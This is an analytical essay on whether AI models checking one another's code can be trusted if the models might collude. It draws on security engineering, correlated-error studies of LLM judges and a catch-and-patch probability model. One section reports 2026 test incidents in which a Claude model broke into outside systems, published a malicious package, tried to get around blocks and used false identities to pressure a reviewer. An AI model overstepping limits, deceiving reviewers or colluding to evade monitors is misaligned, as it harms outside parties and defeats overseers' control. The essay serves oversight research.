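# Can Engineers Design Around a Hostile AI if AI Models May Collude?

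## The question and the terms it uses

Software companies now use AI models both to write programs and to review them. In the simplest arrangement, a person gives one model, the worker, a task such as changing the code that handles refunds in an online shop. The worker writes the code, and a second model, the checker, flags whatever looks wrong. A human engineer reads the flagged passages and decides what to do about them. The rest goes into the product without a person reading it.

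A faulty worker makes mistakes without trying to hide them, so a competent checker has a fair chance of finding them. For example, it might misread a date format and refund some customers twice. A hostile worker pursues something the engineer would forbid, such as a hidden way into the payment system for later use. It therefore has reason to write clean code for months and to put the flaw where checkers seldom look. A checker may still find the flaw, but it won't report it if it is colluding with the worker.

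When one model checks another's code and flags nothing, the engineer can't tell from the empty list whether the code is clean or the two models are working together against her. Some plans for using AI safely are designed to get useful work out of a model even though it may be broken or may want to do harm, usually by having another model check it. Whether such a design works depends a good deal on whether the models would collude.

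### Malfunction, hostility and collusion

A malfunction, such as the double refund, is harmful behaviour that does not aim at harm and does not adapt to the safeguards around it. A hostile AI pursues aims that conflict with its overseers' interests, and it chooses when and how to act in order to succeed. Calling an AI hostile does not imply that it feels hatred or is conscious. Having an aim means only that its behaviour keeps steering towards some outcome as circumstances change, as a chess program steers towards checkmate.

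Worker and checker are roles that any model can fill. The worker might run experiments or answer customers instead of writing code. The checker might review a finished product, or each step as the worker takes it. Using the same model for both roles is often cheapest.

The term "collusion" comes from economics and law. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that it has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. For AI systems, they use it more broadly to mean any unwanted cooperation. For a worker and a checker, collusion can be defined a little more exactly as two or more AIs acting together for a shared advantage against the intentions of the people who run them.

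Firms in a textbook cartel are rivals who would each gain by undercutting the others, so the cartel has to restrain them. Hammond and colleagues point out that AIs may collude with no such rivalry to overcome, because their interests are compatible from the start and only the people in charge object. They call such AIs "jointly misaligned"; "misaligned" is the field's usual word for an AI whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended. An AI that checks another AI's work would need no inducement to collude if the two already shared the same aims.

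Collusion can also be tacit, meaning that it is reached without any exchange of messages about it. The standard illustrations come from pricing. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusted prices based on past prices, competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation which found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 percent across all markets that were not monopolies. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. It is hard to ascribe intent to programs that simple. The case differs considerably from that of a checker that stays silent about a flaw, because a pricing program can adjust to its rival's responses day after day, while a checker may examine a piece of code only once.

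AIs can also coordinate in a way that petrol stations can't. Copies are separate running instances of one trained model, with the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). If the worker and the checker are copies, they resemble each other far more closely than any two people do, and each could in principle predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning that Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality in 1983: my opponent is so like me that it will probably choose as I do, so if I cooperate, it will too. A checker that reasoned this way could let a flaw in the code pass, expecting its copy to do the same for it, without either sending a message that an overseer could intercept.

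Copies can also fail together without colluding. A checker may miss a flaw because it has the same blind spot as the worker that introduced the flaw. In both cases the engineer gets an empty list of flaws, and it takes some care to tell from the outside whether the copies colluded.

### Why the aims stay uncertain and the copies multiply

The way developers make AI models makes it hard to look inside one and see whether it is hostile. They begin with a very large set of weights that encode nothing useful, and a training program adjusts these over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Then they set the model tasks, grade the results and adjust the weights again to make highly graded behaviour more likely. They may also write out how they want the model to behave and train it on that text. But training changes only the weights, and none of them can be read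 as a statement of the model's aims. Grades also depend only on behaviour. When the best answer is also the one that earns the best grade, a model that aims to do the job well and a model that aims only at a good grade will give the same answer, so training can't distinguish them in those cases. Researchers can recover some of what goes on inside a model, and they can test it in situations that tempt it to misbehave. These methods find real faults but can't guarantee that a model is safe, because a hostile model that recognised the test could behave well to pass it.

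So an engineer can plan for hostility without believing that any particular model is hostile, because nobody can yet rule hostility out.

Training a model is also very expensive, while running it afterwards is cheap. Hammond and colleagues observe that because software is easy to duplicate, developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. If a firm hires a thousand programmers, they will be different people, and some of them will report a colleague they catch stealing. If it runs a thousand copies of a model instead, they all have the same dispositions, including any bad ones.

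A firm would give the checking to a model because there is too much code for people to review. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred copies of a model each write a thousand lines of code every ten minutes, which makes 600,000 lines an hour. A careful human reviewer gets through perhaps 300 lines an hour, so to read everything the firm would need 2,000 reviewers working whenever the models were running. Paying them would use up most of the saving from using AI. If a checker model reads all the code and flags one line in a hundred, twenty reviewers can keep up. But no human reads the other 99 percent, so the firm's safety there depends entirely on the checker.

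Collusion matters beyond code review because, according to Hammond and colleagues, many of the more promising methods for making AI safe depend on models not cooperating. Their examples include adversarial training and scalable oversight. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, often using another model to do the searching, and train the model on what they find. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI help to supervise work too difficult for people to judge alone. If models can learn to collude undetected, these methods may not be enough.

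### Where the question came from

People worried about controlling intelligent machines well before such machines existed. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, collects some early warnings in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay with comments from 2025. Alan Turing wrote around 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some point. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that if people lost control to computers, they might never get it back.

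In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Good was already imagining that the machine would help with its own supervision, but he left open what to do with one that was not docile.

One proposed answer was to confine the AI. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) reported Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman devices, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the guards, and over some years of planning the prisoner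 would surely find a way out. Vinge was also sceptical of building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than rivals without them, and competition would favour those rivals. His thought experiment has only one fast mind, guarded by slow humans, and does not consider what would happen if some of the guards were as fast as the prisoner.

A narrower form of confinement lets the machine only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined this design under the name Oracle AI and found that even a system this restricted presents considerable challenges. An answer from a system that knows far more than its questioner can do harm if the questioner acts on it, and a person who could reliably spot bad answers would have less need to ask. The obvious remedy is to have a second oracle check the answer, but the questioner then has the same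 problem as the engineer with the worker and the checker, because the two oracles may collude.

Drexler traces this remedy to conversations with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled that they had discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up; he admitted to "decades of procrastination". According to a footnote in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Minsky urged him to publish the idea that people can get trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems by engineering checks and balances among several diverse systems that do not cooperate. Both accounts are Drexler's own, given decades later. Vinge's article confirms that by 1993 Drexler was arguing for the safe use of untrusted machines, but it mentions only confinement, not using one machine to check another. Drexler published the developed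 argument in a long technical report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which includes a section on the subject.

By then the objection was familiar enough for Drexler to set it out before replying: several systems that capable would collude, defeating any checks among them. A broader, political version of the dispute appears in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a post responding to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book whose authors expect a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) The post contrasts this hope with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, that many equally powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate closely enough to act as one. It adds that even if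 the AIs kept one another in check, they might still function as an unrestrained government in their dealings with humans.

### Three answers

Views on the problem fall roughly into three groups. Some people think engineers can design around a hostile AI, however capable it becomes. Drexler, who is in this group, writes in a section title that collusion among superintelligent oracles, meaning those that perform far above the human level, "can readily be avoided".

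Others hold that engineers can do this until AIs reach some level of capability, beyond which the safeguards fail. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* expresses the doubt behind this view, which is that people cannot be very confident their measures will keep working once AIs are vastly more capable than humans, because nobody has experience with such AIs. Anyone who takes this view needs to say roughly where the limit lies and how the people running the system would notice they were near it.

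The remaining answer is that engineers cannot do this, at least with the AIs for which it would matter most. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* disputes the proposal to play several untrusted AIs off against each other, which assumes that AIs at odds with humanity are probably also at odds with one another. On this view, adding a second AI at odds with humanity leaves humans facing two opponents.

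## Designing against malfunction and designing against hostility

All three answers concern an AI that works against the people running it. Engineers have far more experience with machines that break, and they handle those failures well. An airliner, for example, flies safely even though its parts sometimes fail. But many of their methods work only because faults have no purpose, and those methods can fail against a hostile AI.

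### Random faults and chosen ones

Suppose the engineer at the online shop tests her checker on 3,000 pieces of code, each with a known flaw of the kind that workers usually make, and the checker finds every flaw. If the flaws in actual use come from the same mix, she can be 95 percent confident that the checker misses fewer than one in a thousand. If it missed one in a thousand, the chance of finding all 3,000 would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent.

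A hostile worker looks for a kind of flaw that the checker misses, and it can use that kind again once it has found it. The checker may then miss nearly all of this worker's flaws, even if it misses fewer than one in a thousand ordinary ones. Tests of the worker have a similar weakness. A faulty worker fails about as often under test as it does in similar work afterwards, but a hostile one may recognise the test. If it does, 3,000 perfect trials put no upper limit on how often it fails later.

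The best-known statement of this contrast is in Ross Anderson and Roger Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to verify each other's identity and agree on secret keys. Although a protocol may have only two to five messages, a serious error went unnoticed for twelve years in one published protocol and for seventeen in another, which Needham had helped to design. Anderson and Needham argued that protocols are hard to get right because an opponent who controls the network can alter any message. The designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, and the ordinary unreliable kind Murphy's, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security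 Engineering by Ross Anderson*, added that an adversary, unlike a random fault, keeps trying.

One of their examples is a cash-machine fraud at one of Britain's largest banks. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN on the card, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A random error would almost never have turned one customer's card into a working card for someone else's account, so the design could have passed any number of reliability tests. A criminal noticed the flaw, exploited it and taught others to do the same.

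In most of these protocols, the opponent is an outsider positioned between honest parties. A hostile worker is more like a dishonest employee, who has access because the job requires it. Anderson and Needham describe a system that limits the damage from disloyal staff. A central server helps users set up keys that soon expire, so a firm that catches an employee selling secrets can end all his access at once. Anderson and Needham also report a scheme in which one user could recover a key belonging to others if a second user conspired with him. The scheme failed in the same way if the second user was honest but picked predictable numbers.

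Institutions that can't rule out a disloyal insider often have one insider watch another. The US armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people present must know the work well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. Banks split a vault's combination between two employees for much the same reason. Either person may be disloyal, and the rule still works as long as they don't collude. That is a reasonable assumption when a thief would have to approach a colleague who might report him. The AI worker and checker follow the same pattern, but if they are copies of a hostile model, that model fills both roles and doesn't need to recruit anyone.

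### What a workable design has to do

An engineer could make a hostile AI worker harmless by discarding everything it wrote, so a workable design must first deliver useful output at a tolerable cost. Having people review everything fails that test because their pay would use up most of the saving. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that if a firm requires full review anyway, the reviewers start approving work without reading it, or the firm loses out to a competitor with a less safe product.

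The design must also limit the harm that any single failure can do, including a failure of the checker. Narayanan and Kapoor list several methods that other fields already use. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, a program gets only the access its task needs. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. In the shop, the worker might write its code against a copy of the customer database, and refunds might stop once they passed a daily total. Neither measure depends on the checker noticing a problem. Although a firm can reverse a refund, it can't take back customer records that have leaked, so some harms can't be limited this way.

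Finally, someone has to decide what happens when the checker does catch the worker. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks anyone who proposes such a scheme, "If you catch an AI cheating, what would you do then?"

### Catching the same model fifty times

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a hostile worker makes one attempt after another to plant a flaw. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the checker catches it with probability *c*. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the worker tries again. It may succeed the first time, or the second time after one unnoticed failure, and so on, so its chance of succeeding before the checker catches it is

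*p* + (1 − *p* − *c*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *c*)²*p* + … = *p*/(*p* + *c*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.5, this comes to 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent. That is a good result for a checker that catches only half of all attempts, but it depends on nearly all the other attempts failing on their own.

Only the ratio of *p* to *c* matters here, so a patient adversary is dangerous. A worker that ignores ordinary openings and waits for ones where *p* and *c* are both 0.1 has an even chance of succeeding before it is caught.

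Suppose that after each catch the developer patches the weakness the worker used and puts the same hostile model back to work. If the patches leave *p* and *c* unchanged, every round carries the same risk of about 2 percent. The chance of at least one success reaches one half at around the 35th round and about 63 percent by the 50th, since 1 − (1 − 0.0196)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The patches might lower the total. If each one cut *p* by a tenth, the total over 50 rounds would be about 18 percent. But they might also raise it, because training the model on the attempts that the checker caught may teach it what to avoid next time. If *c* fell by 5 percent each round, the total would be about 99 percent.

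A developer who uses the same checker but withdraws the model for good after the first catch keeps the risk at 2 percent. So the response to a catch matters as much as the catch. The developer has to withdraw every copy of the model, not only the instance that the checker caught. A replacement helps only if its aims are different, and a developer who trains it the same way has no assurance that they are.

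If a harmful model is only malfunctioning, patching it is the right response, and withdrawing a very expensive model over a bug would be wasteful. A developer who has just caught a model doing harm therefore badly wants to know whether it was hostile, but also has a financial reason to conclude that it wasn't.

### The case against assuming hostility

Narayanan and Kapoor think fear of hostile AI gets too much weight. They expect AI to spread through society as electricity and the internet did, and people to remain in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle it. They compare this to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements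 resolved the uncertainty.

They are optimistic mainly because an AI system has to perform reliably on less critical decisions before organisations give it consequential ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with something important.

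That is a good argument about malfunction, because a robot that takes its orders too literally will do so in the shop as well as in the power station, so early trials will expose it. But a hostile robot would behave well in the shop, paying for the paperclips, and the trials would not reveal its hostility. Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection, usually called deceptive alignment, and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and that progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself. They also want the main defences to lie outside the model, such as better-protected infrastructure, which would help against human attackers too.

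Narayanan and Kapoor's outside defences would limit the harm from a hostile model whatever its aims were. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay about human misuse of AI, they write that schools, hospitals and power grids are among many systems still under-defended, and that government efforts to make society more resilient have been underwhelming. Their inside defences include language models that judge the safety of proposed actions, and simpler, more reliable AIs that oversee more capable ones. These inside defences work only if the AIs doing the checking don't collude.

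A more general reply is that designing for the worst case does not require believing it likely. A bank can split its vault combination among staff without suspecting them of theft. Anderson and Needham suggest that imagining a "thoroughly wicked" computer can also help people build systems that tolerate ordinary faults, which is useful even if no model ever turns out to be hostile. For example, a daily limit on refunds stops both a hostile worker and one that misreads dates.

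The reply is weaker for precautions that help only against hostility. Withdrawing a model after one suspicious act is expensive, and so is refusing to rely on a long record of good behaviour. If the risk of hostility is zero, that money is wasted. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend most of the precautions that help against both malfunction and hostility, so for a designer the disagreement is mainly about how much to spend on those that help only against hostility.

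The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that control is sufficient without alignment. Anyone who agrees that control is not sufficient should doubt any plan to get useful work from a hostile AI, whether or not the plan involves a second model.

### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The models were meant to find a secret piece of data in a fictional company's network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had to work out what kind of misbehaviour this was, and at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have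 mistaken real targets for part of the exercise.

In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and revised that judgement. Its greatest concern was an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) that its surroundings were simulated.

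Anthropic's researchers checked whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real. They showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the run, this raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model kept acting outside the exercise about as often as before. It always gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the researchers stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of replays.

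Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. In these four incidents, it found no attempt to conceal anything, no goal beyond the assigned task and no coordination with other agents. In each run a single instance worked alone, so the lack of coordination is little evidence of whether models would collude if they could.

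Neither "malfunction" nor "hostile" describes this conduct well. Mythos 5 was perhaps most like a contractor so determined to finish the job that he ignores every sign he is in the wrong building. "Malfunction" misses how the model adapted to obstacles. It spent hundreds of steps trying different ways to open the accounts it needed, and when Anthropic later simulated a safeguard that blocked its actions, it often tried to get around the block. "Hostile" doesn't fit because the model did not aim at harm. It was pursuing the goal its testers had set and made no effort to hide its methods.

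For a designer, such a worker falls between the two cases. It searches for gaps in the safeguards, so a designer who treats its failures as random will underestimate how often they get through. But it doesn't wait until nobody is looking to misbehave, so tests and logs are still informative. They didn't help beforehand in this case because Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within its bounds, which a configuration error then created. A checker can also miss such a worker's misbehaviour without colluding. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's sincere-sounding account of its surroundings.

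There is some reason to be cautious about calling the conduct benign. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when the researchers told it the answer was a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it hadn't written down. Anthropic also relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had picked out of about 481 million. Claude found no other case as serious as these four, but it was checking models from its own family. METR, an outside evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

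The finding about concealment also leaves out a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. In one of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used false identities to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The developer was reviewing code much as a checker does, and the model was trying to deceive him. Deceiving an outsider is not the same as hiding from one's overseers, but it takes some of the same skills.

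Anthropic's response is an example of patching. According to the September assessment, the company had introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries, one of the changes set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also looked for causes in training. Of two candidate versions of Mythos 5, it had released the one that employees found much more usable. That version had not received some training meant to teach models to accept failure when a task is blocked, and Anthropic now calls leaving it out a mistake. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

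It is disputed whether the newer models are safer. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's scenario because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the lower rates may not carry over to real use. This problem can arise without hostility, but a hostile worker would create it on purpose.

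### Collusion in the EU's code of practice

European regulators have already listed both kinds of failure. The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, describes the code as voluntary, and the European Commission notes that its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

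An appendix to that chapter lists model tendencies that signatories should treat as potential sources of large-scale risk. "Lack of performance reliability" and "misalignment with human intent" are both on the list. The ninth entry is "'colluding' with other AI models/systems", and the tenth covers conflict and poor coordination between AIs. The ninth entry puts "colluding" in quotation marks without defining it, so it is unclear whether the term covers tacit collusion, or two models that merely miss the same flaws. The code also singles out four risks for every signatory to assess, which include loss of control but not collusion.

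The code's glossary addresses hostility more directly, defining insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The definition includes a model copying itself out of its developer's storage. A company that signs the code therefore has to treat its own model as a possible insider threat.

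## How much safety a second model adds

An engineer who doesn't fully trust her checker might add a second one and let code through only if neither finds a flaw. How much safety this adds depends on how often the two checkers miss the same flaws.

### Two checkers and the errors they share

If two checkers each miss a flaw with probability *p*, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Two such checkers that each miss one flaw in ten would together miss one in a hundred.

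Real checkers may not be independent, so the calculation needs one more term. Let *X* equal 1 when one checker misses a flaw and 0 when it catches it, and let *Y* do the same for the other checker. Both miss exactly when *XY* = 1, so the probability of a joint miss is the average value of *XY*. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is that average minus *p*², and their correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance of each, which is *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

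P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

When *r* is 0 the checkers are independent, and when it is 1 they always miss the same flaws.

| Each checker misses | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of flaws | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% of flaws | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.5% | 1% |

Even a modest correlation between the checkers' misses removes most of the benefit of adding a second checker, and the more accurate the checkers are, the larger the share lost. When each checker's miss rate *p* is small, the joint miss rate is close to the correlation *r* times *p*. With *r* = 0.5, the second checker catches only about half of the flaws the first one missed, however accurate the two are.

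Two models show correlated error when they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This can happen without intent, even if the checkers share nothing but the work they are checking. Suppose a fifth of all flaws are subtle, and each checker independently misses a random half of those and catches everything else. Each then misses 10 percent of all flaws, but both miss the same 5 percent, which makes *r* about 0.44. The correlation comes entirely from some flaws being harder to see than others.

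These averages apply to a worker that malfunctions. A hostile worker that knew which flaws were subtle would plant only those, and 25 percent of them would pass both checkers. A second checker still helps, since a single checker would miss half of these flaws.

Collusion is even worse, because if both checkers collude with the worker, every attack they have agreed on passes, whatever *p* and *r* were in testing. It also gives the engineer false reassurance. Suppose one piece of code in a hundred contains a planted flaw and the checkers never raise false alarms. If two independent checkers with *p* = 0.1 both pass a piece of code, the chance that it contains a flaw falls to about 1 in 9,900. With *r* = 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 1,800. If the checkers are colluding, it is still 1 in 100, but an engineer who assumes they are independent will believe it is about 1 in 9,900.

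A small chance of collusion can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the checkers would miss 1 percent of planted flaws when working independently, a 2 percent chance that they are colluding with the worker raises the share that passes to about 3 percent. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't bring that figure below 2 percent if they would all collude too.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

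Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all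 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

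About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one version, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. One involved deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as with the subtle flaws above. They also suggested that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

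Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned only one small program. They took it to mean that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, but not that they are useless. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

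*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reran the experiment with AI coding agents, giving them all the same specification and using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification asks about the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different languages did not reliably help. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

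Voting was still worthwhile. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting could not correct a mistake about circles when all three programs in a group made it.

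Voting among several programs adds less reliability when the same model wrote them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and calculated how much reliability voting would add if failures were independent. Groups of five programs achieved 44 percent of that gain on average, but 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Varying the models' instructions made almost no difference.

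### How alike language models' mistakes are

A checker usually judges work instead of writing its own version. Several groups have measured how much models share errors when they answer questions or act as judges. None of these studies involved a worker trying to fool the judges, so they measure correlated error without collusion.

The largest study, Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), covers more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice would give 33 percent. On another set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. These percentages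 measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't be used as *r* in the formula above.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. A judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those made by the same company.

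Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this bias more closely. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models is 0 for two models that agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 for two that always agree. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and this held after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model did better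 on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models, grouped by ability, and found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish that similarity causes AI judges to favour models like themselves. If the trend continues, AI checkers will share more blind spots with the models they check, just when people find the work hardest to check themselves.

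More recent models fit the pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same result. With *p* = 0.08 and *r* = 0.56, two judges both err on 4.8 percent of cases instead of 0.64 percent, or 7.4 times as often. If the same correlation held in code review and each checker missed one flaw in ten, the second checker would catch only about 40 percent of the flaws the first one missed.

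A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation *r* carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges built from smaller models were worth about 3.5 by this measure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 percent of the time.

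People also tend to make the same errors as each other, but perhaps less than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A model can usefully check the work of a copy of itself. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had proved to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security flaws. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. Because every sample was flawed, a reviewer that always objected would have scored perfectly, so the result may somewhat overstate the models' ability. Still, a model can evidently catch flaws in review that it missed while writing. A copy is therefore a reasonable check against malfunction, but the result is very little evidence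 of how a copy would treat the work of a hostile model.

### Three generals and four

Computer scientists have also worked out how large a group must be to reach agreement when some of its members coordinate their lies. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem using an army besieging a city. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey his. Messages are unsigned, so a traitor can lie about what someone else told him.

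With three generals, a single traitor can defeat any plan. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant has to attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant honestly reports, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

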